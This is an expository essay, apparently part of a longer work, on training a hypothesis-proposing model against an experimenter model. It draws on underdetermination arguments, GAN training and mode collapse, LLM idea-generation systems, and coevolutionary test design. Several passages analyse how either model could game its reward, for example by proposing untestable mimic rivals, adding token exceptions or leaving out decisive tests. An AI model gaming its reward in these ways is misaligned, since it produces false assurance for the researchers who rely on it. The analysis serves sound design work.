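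Mimics are easy to write. The philosopher André Kukla gave recipes for turning any theory T into a rival with the same observable consequences, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* describes several. In one rival, all of T's observable consequences are true but T itself is false. In another, the world obeys T whenever someone is observing it and some other theory the rest of the time. For the seedlings, the generator can create a mimic just by proposing that the soil has plenty of nitrogen but behaves in every test as if it had none.

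Kukla was defending the first premise of an argument for *underdetermination*, the view that evidence can't single out one theory. That premise is that every theory has incompatible rivals that predict exactly the same observations. The second is that only those observations give any reason to believe one theory over another. Together, the premises imply that scientists never have good grounds for believing the theory they choose.

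Nelson Goodman's *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) describes a rival hypothesis that makes the same predictions as the original until a chosen future date. Something is "grue" if it is green and examined before that date, or blue and not examined before it. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits the claim that all emeralds are grue as well as it fits the claim that all emeralds are green. The claims disagree only about emeralds that nobody examines before the date. A generator could likewise propose that nitrogen revives seedlings until the project ends and kills them from the next day. If the researchers extend the project and refute this, the generator can choose a later date.

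### Laudan and Leplin's reply

In 1991 Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin argued that rivals with identical observable consequences are rarer and less damaging than philosophers supposed. Singh's (2022) seminar handout, *Empirical Equivalence & Underdetermination*, lays out their argument. What scientists can observe depends on their instruments. Theories yield predictions only when combined with auxiliary assumptions, which scientists revise and add to as they learn more. So two theories that agree on every test available today may make different predictions once the instruments or assumptions change.

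The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that defenders of underdetermination can concede this and still insist that a theory is in trouble as long as it always has some equivalent rival, even if the rival changes over time. This reply is strong in the two-model contest because the generator only has to propose a rival that matches the favoured hypothesis on the tests available this round. When a new instrument can tell the two apart, the generator can write another rival.

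Laudan and Leplin also argued that theories with the same observable consequences can differ in how well the evidence supports them. One of their examples is continental drift, which implies that every region's climate has changed and that old magnetic rocks now point in different directions from before. Finding such rocks supports drift, and so indirectly supports the claim about climate, even though that claim implies nothing about magnetism. A rival that predicted the same climate record but had no connection to drift would not get this support.

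Conversely, a true prediction may give a theory no support. Suppose someone claims that reading scripture brings on puberty, makes 1,000 boys read it from the age of seven, and finds nine years later that all of them have reached puberty. The prediction came true, but the boys would have reached puberty anyway. Likelihood scoring handles this case well because the ordinary explanation predicts the same result, so the claim gains no advantage over it. A control group would then show which explanation is right.

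Indirect support is harder to turn into a scoring rule. Tulodziecki reports Okasha's objection that Laudan and Leplin's argument relies on principles of confirmation that contradict each other. A generator could also copy the larger theory along with the small one, producing the hypothesis that the continents only behave as if they had drifted.

In *Refusing the Devil's Bargain*, Stanford (2001) gives a better reason not to be troubled by Kukla's rivals. He complains that recipes for generating them merely exchange underdetermination for "familiar philosophical chestnuts", such as the demon that might be deceiving us about everything. Tulodziecki adds that a recipe guaranteed to work on every theory threatens scientific knowledge in particular less than a rival constructed for one theory. This suggests a quick check for training, which is whether the generator's objection to the nitrogen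 hypothesis would work just as well against any other. If it would, the objection gives no information about nitrogen.

### Keeping mimics out

A *complexity penalty* penalizes the generator for every extra assumption, for instance by the number of bits needed to state the rival. Kukla's recipes add a clause to the favoured hypothesis, so the resulting rivals are usually longer. If the clause takes ten bits and each bit halves the starting weight, the mimic starts at 1,024 to 1 against, and no result can improve those odds because both hypotheses predict the same results. A serious rival with the same handicap would catch up in 19 trials if it gained 0.53 bits of evidence per trial.

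Reducing the mimic's weight doesn't stop the generator from proposing it, however, and the experimenter still earns nothing in that round. The penalty has to come out of the generator's reward, and a small one isn't enough. With the general-purpose fertiliser, proposing the phosphorus rival loses the generator only 0.05 bits under the closeness reward, so a penalty of 0.1 bits makes the mimic a worse choice. Once the experimenter learns to use nitrogen alone, proposing phosphorus loses 0.53 bits, and the mimic becomes the better choice again. Better tests therefore increase the generator's incentive to propose the mimic. Under the closeness reward, a penalty of more than one bit is always enough, provided some serious rival escapes it, because a test can't yield more than one bit when there are two equally likely hypotheses. Losses under the survival reward have no such limit.

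The penalty for longer hypotheses also depends on the language in which the program measures length. Goodman imagined a second word, "bleen", with blue and green swapped. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need to mention a date to define "green", so neither vocabulary is simpler in itself. Goodman proposed preferring words with a longer record of use in predictions. Measuring length in ordinary English does roughly that, which helps against grue but not when the right answer needs a new concept. Prout's hypothesis, for example, survived only because Rutherford's school stretched the idea of a pure element.

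A preference for simplicity will not settle many serious disputes either. Tulodziecki argues that in real controversies every rival theory has some of the qualities scientists value, such as simplicity or explanatory power.

A second possible rule requires every rival to differ from the favoured hypothesis by some minimum amount on at least one feasible test. Phosphorus passes because a test with nitrogen alone would separate it from the favourite by 0.53 bits, and an exact mimic fails. The rule also removes rewordings, such as "the soil's nitrogen is too low" offered as a rival to "the soil lacks nitrogen". *The Identical Rivals Response to Underdetermination* (Frost-Arnold and Magnus, 2010) examines arguments for and against treating supposed rivals as one theory in different words. A program that treated rivals this way whenever their predictions matched would be applying what the Stanford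 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inductive Logic* describes as a version of positivism, and it would lose explanations that really are different.

Both the experimenter and the generator can exploit the required difference. If the experimenter controls the list of feasible tests, it can leave out the test of nitrogen alone. The remaining test separates phosphorus from the favourite by only 0.05 bits, so with a minimum of 0.1 the program would reject phosphorus, the most serious rival, as a mimic. The generator can cheat by adding a token difference, such as claiming that nitrogen works except when someone applies it at midnight. The experimenter could refute that in one night, but the generator could then move the exception to one in the morning.

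To stop this, the program could ban rivals that are *parasitic* on the favoured hypothesis, meaning rivals that predict whatever it predicts, plus an exception or a denial. The ban covers Kukla's recipes, the midnight rival, and a bare list of the favoured hypothesis's observable consequences. Stanford (2023), in *Notes to Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, says such a list changes the subject, because the question was what lies behind the observations.

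But good science often has a parasitic form. Astronomers proposed Neptune as an addition to Newton's theory, and "the soil lacks nitrogen, except in the wet corner" may be what a gardener needs to know. Even Kukla's idea that the world behaves differently when observed is a routine concern in research on people, since hospital staff wash their hands more often when someone is watching. A sensible ban would allow an exception if the generator gives a reason for it that has other testable consequences. Someone would then have to judge the reason, which brings back some of the discretion that a scoring rule was supposed to remove.

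### Survivors that deserve to survive

Some equivalent rivals come from physics rather than from a general recipe for constructing them. The philosopher John Earman pointed out that a theory with curved spacetime and no gravitational force can reproduce the predictions of Newtonian gravity. He also noted that general relativity allows universes with different overall shapes that no observer could tell apart, even one who lived forever. A generator that proposed either of these would identify a real limit on what tests can show. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers of science doubt that such cases are common outside highly mathematical theories. They side with Philip Kitcher, who asks to see an actual rival before giving up any confidence in a theory. The two-model scheme likewise requires the generator to produce an actual rival.

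Sometimes the proper response is to remove a claim from the favoured hypothesis. Newton believed that the universe as a whole is at rest, but his laws give the same predictions if it is drifting at any constant speed. Kyle Stanford advises dropping the claim about absolute motion, since the theory itself implies that nobody could have evidence for it. If a mimic differs from the favoured hypothesis only on a point like this, it shows that the hypothesis contains a claim its predictions don't depend on, and training should arguably reward the generator for proposing it.

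In other cases the rivals differ, but the available tests are too weak to separate them. If nitrogen is the cause and the gardener can buy only general-purpose fertiliser, it would take about 60 beds, on average, to reach odds of 1,000 to 1 against phosphorus. With a nitrogen-only fertiliser it would take about four. Until someone obtains that fertiliser, the honest conclusion is "nitrogen or phosphorus", which is enough to justify buying the general-purpose bag. Physicists were in a similar position before 1919 when, according to Tulodziecki, they could not decide from the evidence between Newton's theory with Vulcan and general relativity without it. Eddington's eclipse observations that year favoured general relativity.

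A program that scores every survivor as either a win for the generator or a breach of the rules cannot record any of this. It needs a third verdict, "unresolved", which keeps the rival on the list and stops the experimenter from claiming to have refuted it. To avoid rewarding mimics, the program could reward the generator for an unresolved rival only if it also describes an observation, feasible or not, that would separate the two explanations. Phosphorus would meet that condition, but Earman's universes would not, so a person would have to review cases like that.

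## Two-network training: what generative adversarial networks show

Two models trained against each other may learn poorly even when the rules for rewarding rivals are good. Each may keep adjusting to the other without either improving, or one may settle on a single trick. Researchers have studied these problems most in the *generative adversarial network*, or GAN, in which one neural network produces fake data and another learns to tell it from real data. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) compared the two networks to counterfeiters and police.

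### How a GAN works

The GAN's *generator* turns random numbers into samples, such as images of handwritten digits. Its *discriminator* looks at a sample x and outputs D(x), the probability that x is real. One score covers both networks:

V = average of log₂ D(x) over real samples + average of log₂(1 − D(x)) over generated samples

The discriminator's training raises V and the generator's training lowers it, so the game is zero-sum. In each round, the program draws a batch of real samples and a batch of fakes and adjusts the discriminator's parameters slightly to raise V. It then draws new fakes and adjusts the generator's parameters slightly to lower V.

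Suppose x turns up with probability p(x) among real samples and q(x) among generated ones. The best possible discriminator outputs

D(x) = p(x) ÷ [p(x) + q(x)]

which is Bayes' rule for a sample that is equally likely to come from either source. Putting this back into the score gives

V = −2 + 2 × JSD(p, q)

JSD is the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, a measure of how different two distributions are. In bits, it runs from zero for identical distributions to one for distributions that don't overlap. Against the best discriminator, the generator minimises the JSD between its own distribution and the real one, and it reaches the minimum only by reproducing the real distribution exactly. The best discriminator then outputs 1/2 for every input.

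For example, suppose half the real images show a 3 and half show an 8, but the generator draws only 3s. The best discriminator assigns each 3 a probability of 1/3 of being real and each 8 a probability of 1. V is then about −1.38 and the divergence is 0.31 bits. If the generator drew both digits equally often, V would fall to −2, so the objective penalises leaving out the 8s.

Goodfellow and colleagues proved that the generator's distribution converges to the real one if the discriminator reaches its best answer at every step and each small update acts directly on the distribution. In practice, training updates a network's parameters instead. Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) says there was no proof either way about whether training converges in that case.

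### Learners that bet on experiments

Jürgen Schmidhuber trained two networks against each other more than twenty years before generative adversarial networks were introduced. In his 1990 system, a controller chooses actions and a world model predicts what will happen. The model's error is the controller's reward, so the controller learns to choose actions whose results the model predicts badly.

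*Learning One Abstract Bit at a Time Through Self-Invented Experiments* (Herrmann, Kirsch and Schmidhuber, 2022) explains that an agent rewarded for its model's prediction errors may get stuck in front of a television showing static, because the model can never predict the next picture. In 1991 Schmidhuber proposed rewarding improvements in prediction instead, and a 1995 version rewarded the information gained. Choosing experiments by expected information gain avoids the same problem, because static that looks equally random under every hypothesis can't tell the hypotheses apart.

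In the 1997 system, two learners agree on an experiment in the form of a small computer program and bet on a yes-or-no result. Herrmann and colleagues give the example of betting on whether storage cell 15 will contain the number 5 when the program stops. The winner gets 1 and the loser gets −1. Either learner can refuse an experiment. Neither gains anything if both make the same forecast, and bets on random results average zero, so a learner gains most from questions it can answer and its opponent gets wrong.

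This betting game is closer to the two-model scheme than a GAN is, because the result of an experiment decides who wins. But both learners help choose the experiment, and neither has to propose an explanation that fits earlier data. A learner that expects to lose can also refuse the bet and score zero, the same score a mimic rival gets under the survival reward. The experiments were also computations, so wasting one was a much smaller loss than wasting a season of growing seedlings.

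Schmidhuber (2019) argues that GANs are a special case of the 1990 system. In his account, the generator's output is the action, and the environment returns 1 if that output belongs to a given set and 0 otherwise. He also argues, contrary to a published claim, that *predictability minimization*, another of his methods with two opposed networks, is a minimax game. Schmidhuber (2010) described the 1990 and 1997 systems in a survey four years before the GAN paper, though popular accounts, such as one in MIT Technology Review, usually credit Goodfellow with inventing GANs.

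Schmidhuber is right that both designs train one network to maximise what the other minimises. His claim that GANs are a special case is less convincing. A generated image almost never matches a training image exactly, so the environment would return 0 nearly every time, and a predictor that saw only generated images could always predict 0. The GAN's discriminator has something to learn because it also trains on real images.

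### Where the comparison with rival hypotheses breaks down

In the two-model scheme, the experimenter plays the role of the GAN's discriminator and the rival generator plays the role of its generator. Under the closeness reward, the favoured hypothesis's predictions serve as the real data. For a single test, the match is exact, because the Jensen–Shannon divergence between two hypotheses' predictions equals the information the test is expected to give about which one is true, if both are equally likely beforehand. For the general-purpose fertiliser test, this is the same 0.05 bits that separated the phosphorus and nitrogen hypotheses.

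A perfect result for a GAN would therefore be a failure here, because a rival that exactly copies the favoured hypothesis's predictions is a mimic. If the convergence proof applied to the closeness reward, training would be guaranteed to produce mimics unless the rules of the contest excluded them.

Switching to the survival reward makes real results the target, but results are scarce. The seedling example has only two beds, whereas the standard collection of handwritten digits has 60,000 training images. The rival generator also has no sample of true rivals to imitate, because it is meant to find explanations that researchers have overlooked. This makes its failures harder to notice. If a GAN trained on digits never draws an 8, anyone can see the omission, but researchers have no complete list of explanations for a failing seedbed against which to check the generator's proposals.

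Hypotheses also consist of words, but a GAN's generator needs output that can vary continuously. It learns by calculating how a slight change to each pixel would alter the discriminator's output, and a word can't be changed slightly in this way. Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* suggests reinforcement learning as one solution, but the generator then receives only a score for each attempt, with no direction for improving it.

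Researchers disagree about whether the two networks need to be equally strong. In *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks*, Metz, Poole and colleagues (2016) warn that if one becomes much more powerful, the other no longer gets a useful learning signal. Goodfellow, in the tutorial, thinks a dominant discriminator is fine. When it rejects every early fake with near certainty, he would keep it accurate and train the generator to raise log D(x) on fakes instead of lowering log(1 − D(x)). That advice may carry over to a strong experimenter, because the rival generator's losses in bits still distinguish bad rivals from worse ones. The advice does not help when the rival generator dominates by proposing a mimic.

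### A game with two tests and two rivals

A small game shows how training can go wrong even when both models have sensible rewards. Suppose a lack of nitrogen is stunting the seedlings, and every test gives a clear result. Test A adds only nitrogen, and test B adds a fungicide but no fertiliser. Rival 1 is a lack of phosphorus, and rival 2 is a root infection that well-fed seedlings can outgrow.

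The seedlings recover under test A, which rules out rival 1 but is what rival 2 predicts. They don't recover under test B, which rules out rival 2 but is what rival 1 predicts. The experimenter scores 1 for ruling out the rival and 0 otherwise, and the rival generator gets the negative of that score.

| | Rival 1: phosphorus | Rival 2: infection |
|---|---|---|
| Test A: nitrogen alone | 1 | 0 |
| Test B: fungicide alone | 0 | 1 |

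If the experimenter settles on test A, the rival generator switches to rival 2. When the experimenter then learns to use test B, the rival generator returns to rival 1, and the cycle repeats without either model improving overall.

Making the changes gradual doesn't solve the problem. Let x be how far the experimenter's probability of choosing test A is above 1/2, and let y be how far the rival generator's probability of choosing rival 1 is above 1/2. The experimenter's average score is then

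1/2 + 2xy

Apart from the constants, this is the game V = xy that Goodfellow's tutorial sets as an exercise. The equilibrium is at x = y = 0, where both players mix evenly. If both players adjust at the same time in infinitesimal steps, they circle it forever at a constant distance. With larger steps, they spiral outwards. At a step size of 0.1 in the tutorial's version, each round of updates increases their distance from the equilibrium by about 0.5%, so the distance doubles in about 140 rounds.

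By choosing between the tests with equal probability, the experimenter exposes the rival half the time, whichever rival the generator proposes. It can't do better than half if the generator also chooses between the rivals with equal probability. But if the generator gets stuck proposing phosphorus, the experimenter learns to run test A every time and exposes the rival in every round. The nitrogen hypothesis has then passed every test without anyone checking for an infection, so adding a second model has not prevented false assurance.

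The order of moves matters just as much when one player can see the other's actual choice. If the rival generator sees the test before choosing, it always picks the rival that survives, and the experimenter scores 0. The experimenter scores 1 if it sees the rival first. When each player sees only the probabilities of the other's choices, the order makes no difference and the experimenter's best score is 1/2.

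The experimenter in the two-model scheme moves first, so it always scores 0 here if it may run only one test per round, as it did when measuring the parabola at a single input. The designers could let it commit to both tests, which together expose either rival. If they can afford only one test, the program could draw it at random after the rival generator has made its proposal, which restores the score of 1/2.

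### Mode collapse and attempts to cure it

A *mode* is a cluster of similar data, such as all the images of one digit. In *mode collapse*, the generator produces only a few modes and misses the rest. The tutorial connects this to the order in which the two networks are optimized. If the discriminator is fixed, the generator does best by producing only the image that the discriminator rates most likely to be real. Varying the output helps only if training accounts for how the discriminator will respond. Ordinary GAN training updates both networks together, which is meant to account for that response, but the generator often behaves as if the discriminator were fixed. According to the tutorial, complete collapse is rare, but partial collapse, such as producing many views of the same dog, is common.

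A rival generator is supposed to return the strongest rival to a favoured hypothesis under a given test, so returning a single rival for that pair is not always a fault. The model has a problem if it keeps returning the same rival when the test changes. Checking for collapse therefore means varying the tests and seeing whether the rivals change.

Metz and colleagues tried to prevent collapse by training the generator to account for how the discriminator would change in response. Before each generator update, their program simulates several future discriminator updates, which they call *unrolling*, and calculates how a change in the generator would affect the score after those updates. They first tested this on eight clusters of points arranged in a circle. An ordinary GAN moved from one cluster to the next and never covered more than one at a time. With ten unrolled steps, the generator quickly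 spread over all eight.

The harder task had 1,000 modes, one for each combination of three handwritten digits. The table gives the average number of modes the generator produced.

| Discriminator's size relative to the generator | No unrolling | 1 step | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 30.6 | 65.4 | 236.4 | 327.2 |
| One half | 628.0 | 523.6 | 732.0 | 817.4 |

Unrolling helped, although the larger discriminator did slightly worse with one step than with none, which could easily be chance. Doubling the discriminator's size helped even more, raising the count from about 31 to 628 without any unrolling. This suggests that the variety of a rival generator's output may depend heavily on how capable the experimenter is. In the two-model scheme, the closest equivalent to unrolling would be to predict which test the experimenter will run next and favour rivals that survive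 that test too.

A second remedy is to show the discriminator several samples at once. *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (Salimans et al., 2016) calls this *minibatch discrimination*. The discriminator measures how close each sample is to the others in its batch, so it can detect a batch of near-identical images even if each one looks real. Goodfellow's tutorial reports that this reduced collapse so much that other defects became more obvious, such as animals with the wrong number of body parts. It also warns that small changes to the similarity measure made the results much worse. The 2021 survey *Generative Adversarial Networks and Adversarial Autoencoders* still presents the method as a way to resolve mode collapse.

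Following the same idea, the rival generator would propose ten rivals together and lose reward if they were all alike. A GAN's discriminator can compare the variety in a fake batch with that in a real one, but there is no real batch of rivals, so the designers would have to decide how much variety to demand. A generator penalized for similarity could also pad the list with trivial variations.

Another approach uses several generators and picks one at random for each sample. In the game above, one generator stuck on phosphorus and another stuck on infection would together produce an even mixture, although each has collapsed. Arora, Ge and colleagues proved in 2017 that a large enough mixture can reach an approximate equilibrium. They also proved that a generator that produces only a limited number of different outputs can satisfy a discriminator of limited size, so a contest that looks balanced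 may still have poor coverage.

Later GANs did better on the 1,000-mode task. In 2018 Lin, Khetan and colleagues reported that PacGAN, whose discriminator judges small packs of samples together, produced all 1,000 modes in a version of the task. But in 2021 Dhariwal and Nichol found that diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images and have no opponent, made better images than GANs while covering more of the data. Work on evolving populations suggests that keeping an archive of old opponents could also remedy cycling. Hypothesis generators may start from a worse position than image generators did, since language models often sample narrowly even before adversarial training.

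### GAN-inspired systems that write hypotheses

*InfAL* (Guo, Shariatmadari and colleagues, 2025) uses the GAN idea to improve research proposals without changing any model's parameters. One language-model agent writes an idea. A second, the optimizer, criticises it, and the first agent revises it. A third agent, called the discriminator, decides whether the new version is a significant improvement on the previous one, and the process stops if it isn't.

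The discriminator here is a language model that makes its judgments without any experiment. It is also a weak opponent, because it mainly decides when to stop, while the optimizer gives the writer helpful criticism.

To measure quality, Guo and colleagues took 500 papers published in 2024 and gave the system abstracts from each paper's references. The system wrote three ideas per paper, and GPT-4o ranked them alongside the published paper's idea, without labels showing which was which. The score is the share of generated ideas that rank above the published one.

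| Method, using GPT-4o | Novelty | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| First idea | 0.808 | 0.171 |
| Self-reflection | 0.952 | 0.342 |
| InfAL | 0.981 | 0.550 |

Guo and colleagues report a 322% improvement in feasibility, but the score rose to 3.2 times its starting value, which is an increase of 222%. Self-reflection, in which one agent criticises and revises its own work, produced about 83% of the gain in novelty and 45% of the gain in feasibility, so the extra agents matter mainly for feasibility.

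In a test on 100 papers, Guo and colleagues removed the discriminator and fixed the process at seven rounds. Feasibility fell from 0.521 to 0.220, while novelty barely changed. Much of the discriminator's benefit seems to come from stopping the process at the right time.

The scores are open to doubt because GPT-4o ranked ideas that it had also written. As a check, ten PhD students ranked a small sample, and their agreement with GPT-4o was 90% for novelty and 70% for feasibility. Agreement here is one minus the difference between the two scores. The 70% is less reassuring than it sounds, because two judges who ranked the four ideas at random would average about 58%. The check is therefore weaker for feasibility, which had the larger claimed improvement.

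*HypoForge* has a more elaborate discriminator, but it too is a language model. It gives each hypothesis a pass or fail on falsifiability, consistency with theory and whether data could verify it. Any failure sets the score to zero. Otherwise the score is the geometric mean of four grades, for empirical grounding, causal plausibility, clarity and novelty. During training, the program also compares the hypotheses with a set of reference answers. Another agent turns all this feedback into written advice, which the hypothesis writer uses in the next round. Unlike the discriminator in a GAN, this one never trains against the writer.

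The paper describes this as judging a whole batch of hypotheses, including the batch's diversity. But the quality score is the average of the individual scores, so ten copies of one good hypothesis could score as well as ten different ones. Only the comparison with the reference answers rewards the writer for proposing a wider range of hypotheses.

The experiments used 13 tasks, such as predicting which news headlines people click on, with about half held out for evaluation. The learned advice raised the quality score from 0.724 to 0.785, compared with 0.761 for advice written by people. This is weak evidence, because the discriminator that guided the training also assigned the scores. A better measure, the match with reference hypotheses, rose from 0.409 without advice to 0.648 with the learned advice, compared with 0.579 for advice that a language model wrote without feedback. With only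 three runs and a spread of 0.142 around the 0.648 figure, the advantage over advice written without feedback is uncertain.

*HypoForge* has a separate stage that tests hypotheses by writing and running code on existing data. Learned advice raised its pass rate from 0.562 to 0.659. The pass rate is the share of reference hypotheses for which the analysis finds statistically significant support. All the reference hypotheses are treated as true, so an agent that found support for everything would get a perfect score. The hypothesis writer also never receives the test results and learns only from the discriminator's scores and the reference answers. To make the system a real contest between hypotheses, its designers would have to test false hypotheses too and base the writer's reward on the results.

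## Simulations with evolving populations of models and tests

An older family of simulations does select explanations according to test results. *Nonlinear System Identification Using Coevolution of Models and Tests* (Bongard and Lipson, 2005) describes the *estimation-exploration algorithm*, which evolves explanations of a hidden system alongside tests to run on that system. The hidden systems were also simulated, so Bongard and Lipson could check how closely the winning explanation matched the true system.

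An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidates, scores them, replaces weak ones with altered copies of better ones, and repeats. It needs only a score for each candidate, so it can search among programs or wiring diagrams, which a GAN's generator can't adjust in small steps. Here there are two populations, one of models and one of tests. A model scores well if it fits every result collected so far, and a test scores well if the best models predict different results for it.

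The models correspond to admissible rivals and the tests to the experimenter's choices. But there is no favoured hypothesis, and a model isn't rewarded for imitating another model's predictions, so there is no incentive for mimicry. The program also removes strawmen, because it discards models that fit the data badly before designing the next test.

### One full cycle

The simplest hidden system in the paper is a machine with ten internal states. It reads a ten-digit string of 0s and 1s, moves from state to state according to each digit, and accepts or rejects the string depending on its final state. The algorithm has to work out the machine's structure from which strings it accepts and rejects, a task known as grammar induction.

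1. The program sends one random string to the hidden machine and records the answer.
2. It creates 200 random candidate machines, in two groups of 100 that never mix, and evolves them for 50 generations. A candidate's score depends on how many of the recorded answers it reproduces. The best machine from each group goes forward.
3. It creates 200 random strings and evolves them for 50 generations, favouring strings on which the two machines disagree.
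4. It sends the winning string to the hidden machine, adds the answer to the record, and goes back to step 2. Each group starts again from random machines plus its previous best.

With k models, Bongard and Lipson (2005), in *Active Coevolutionary Learning of Deterministic Finite Automata*, score a string by

disagreement = 1 − 2 × |1/2 − share of the k models that accept it|

This score closely tracks expected information gain. If four equally likely models split two against two, the score is 1 and the expected gain is one bit. A three-to-one split scores 0.5 and has an expected gain of 0.81 bits, and a string on which all four agree has none. When two models disagree, the answer must count against one of them, which is what Platt asked of an experiment.

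The program keeps the two groups apart because a single population would soon fill up with near-copies of one machine. Its members would then agree about every string, which could easily be mistaken for certainty and would leave the program no way to choose a useful test. Bongard and Lipson warn that failing to find a divisive test may mean that the models are perfect, that the search for tests is poor, or that no test can reveal some part of the system. Even a perfect score leaves some doubt about the wiring, since machines with different wiring can give the same answer to every string.

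### Evolved tests against random ones

Bongard and Lipson generated 30 hidden machines and ran each method 40 times on each. One control was the same algorithm with random strings instead of evolved ones, and the other was an ordinary evolutionary search given the answers to all 1,024 possible strings from the start. Evolved strings led to a perfect model with fewer queries on 21 machines and made no significant difference on the other nine. On 14 machines, the full algorithm also needed less computation than either control.

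Evolved tests help most when the hidden machine accepts few strings. One standard test machine accepts 2.4% of strings, so collecting 100 accepted examples at random would take about 4,170 queries. Partly correct models tend to disagree about these rare accepted strings, so the algorithm finds more of them.

The second 2005 paper compares the algorithm with an established method that learns from random strings. After 204 queries to an eight-state machine that accepts about 10% of strings, the algorithm's models averaged 93% accuracy on new strings, and the established method's models averaged 62%. The result is not decisive, because a model that rejected every string would score about 90%.

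The same paper has some evidence that a complexity penalty helps. When two models fit equally well, the algorithm keeps the one with fewer states. On one eight-state machine, the full version found a perfect model after 93 cycles. Without the preference for small models, or with random strings, it found none in 100 cycles. Bongard and Lipson illustrate this with only one machine, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

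The results for gene networks are less favourable. A test sets the starting concentrations of the genes' products, and the network returns the concentrations some time later. Bongard and Lipson favoured tests that avoid final concentrations of zero or the maximum, because many different networks could produce such extremes. They did not score these tests by disagreement. Across 80 networks, with about 55 tests per run, evolved tests beat random ones only in the largest and most densely connected group, whose networks had ten genes, each regulated by all ten. In the other three groups, random tests did as well.

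The robot experiments used even fewer tests. A simulated four-legged robot had one of 13 kinds of trouble, such as losing part of a leg, and the program had to diagnose it from sensor readings and find a new way to walk. Ten trials on the damaged robot were enough for a significant recovery in ten of the 13 cases. For the lost leg, evolving a new gait directly on the robot took about 1,500 trials, and the robot walked only half as far. But the program chose each trial for how far it was expected to move the robot, not for how much the models disagreed about it, and the experiments included no comparison with random trials. Most of the reduction in trials probably came from having a simulator to practise in.

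A later experiment on a physical four-legged robot did use disagreement between models to choose tests. The robot had to infer the layout of its own body from 16 movements. It succeeded in 13 of 30 attempts when it chose movements on which its candidate models' predictions differed, and in 8 of 30 when it chose movements at random. That difference could be chance, but the models' average error was clearly lower with the chosen movements, at 7.3 cm against 9.7 cm.

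### When the tests become too hard

Always choosing the test on which the candidate models disagree most can backfire. Zykov, Bongard and Lipson tried this in *Co-evolutionary Variance Can Guide Physical Testing in Evolutionary System Identification*, using a simulated double pendulum (one rod hanging from another), which moves chaotically. The candidate models were sets of linear equations, which can approximate its motion only briefly. In ten runs, the models' error on the collected data rose sharply within eight cycles, while their error on a separate, fixed set of tests did not improve.

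This failure is called *disengagement*. Evolution depends on some candidates scoring better than others. If the tests are so hard that every model fails about equally badly, the scores no longer show which models to keep, and the population drifts.

Another experiment in the paper suggests that the tests that most divide the models are poor ones to learn from, at least early on. The hidden system was a pair of nonlinear equations. Zykov and colleagues trained 300 models on a single test and measured how much each of 500 random tests divided the ten best. They then trained the models further on each of those tests separately, starting from the same population each time. The more a test had divided the models, the larger the resulting best model's error on new tests tended to be. Expected information gain assumes that the right hypothesis is already on the list and only needs more weight, but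 an evolving population has to discover it, and a very surprising result may not indicate which way to search.

Zykov and colleagues control the difficulty in three ways:

- A *test bank* holds results that the models can't yet explain. In the experiment with nonlinear equations, a result goes into the bank if the best model's error stays above 0.1, and it returns once adding it would leave the error below 0.2.
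- *Roll-back* undoes a bad cycle. If a new test pushes the error up and out of an acceptable range, the program restores both populations to their last successful state, banks the test, and looks for one that causes less disagreement. The general outline halves the target each time, while the pendulum experiment cut it to a hundredth.
- *Adjustable effort* changes how many generations the program spends looking for a divisive test, between one and 32, according to how well the models coped with the previous one. The paper contradicts itself about which outcome should raise the number.

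There is little evidence that these methods work. With roll-back, the pendulum models' error on the collected data rose in the middle of a 16-cycle run and then fell, but the paper shows only one such run. For the nonlinear equations, Zykov and colleagues ran three versions 30 times each: random tests, evolved tests with fixed effort, and evolved tests with adjustable effort. Both evolved versions needed fewer trials than random testing, but Zykov and colleagues described the differences as slight.

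The two-model scheme could disengage in the same way if the rival generator always found a rival that no feasible test can rule out. Storing the rivals would help, because the program could mark a hard one as unresolved, train the experimenter on easier ones for a while, and return to the hard one later.

Banking results is more worrying, because researchers also protect pet theories by setting aside observations that no current model explains. A program could reasonably leave a banked result out of training, but it should still count that result when it reports how well the favoured hypothesis fits the data.

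### One rival per niche

Isolating two groups is a crude way to keep explanations different. *Quality-diversity search* looks for a collection of good candidates that differ from one another. Novelty search, an earlier related method developed by Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, selects candidates for behaving unlike earlier ones and ignores how good they are. Training a rival generator that way would reward it for proposing absurd explanations.

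*MAP-Elites*, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015, selects for quality again but makes candidates compete only with others of the same kind. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes the procedure. The designers choose a few features and divide their range into cells, or niches, which form an archive. The program puts some initial candidates in their cells. It then repeatedly picks an entry at random, alters a copy, scores the copy and works out which cell it belongs to. If that cell is empty or holds a lower-scoring candidate, the program puts the copy there. Otherwise it discards the copy.

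For the seedlings, suppose the features are the causal mechanism (nutrients, water or disease) and the complexity of the explanation (one cause or two). The favoured hypothesis is still a lack of nitrogen, the chosen test is the general-purpose fertiliser, and the score is the closeness reward. The rival that the test separates least from the favourite therefore wins each cell. The archive starts with a lack of phosphorus, at 0.05 bits, and bad drainage, at 0.40. A language model then proposes four variations, all of which fit the existing data:

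- A lack of potassium, with a 60% chance of recovery, is 0.09 bits from the favourite. It belongs in the same cell as phosphorus and loses.
- A root infection, with a 50% chance of recovery, is 0.15 bits away. It is weaker than phosphorus but enters an empty cell, so it stays.
- A shortage of both phosphorus and potassium, with an 80% chance, is only 0.01 bits away. It goes into the two-cause cell. Without the complexity feature it would have displaced phosphorus.
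- Soil that dries out between waterings, with a 30% chance, is 0.30 bits away and replaces bad drainage.

| Mechanism | One cause | Two causes |
|---|---|---|
| Nutrients | Phosphorus (0.05 bits) | Phosphorus and potassium (0.01 bits) |
| Water | Soil drying out (0.30 bits) | Empty |
| Disease | Root infection (0.15 bits) | Empty |

The archive improves coverage, because a generator that kept proposing phosphorus would never have proposed an infection. It also limits the damage from a mimic, which can take over only one cell unless the generator writes a separate mimic for each.

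But the closeness reward is still biased within each cell. If bad drainage is the real problem, the archive has just discarded the right answer. The remaining water explanation might lead someone to check the drainage, but only by luck. The survival reward would be a better way to choose which explanation each cell keeps.

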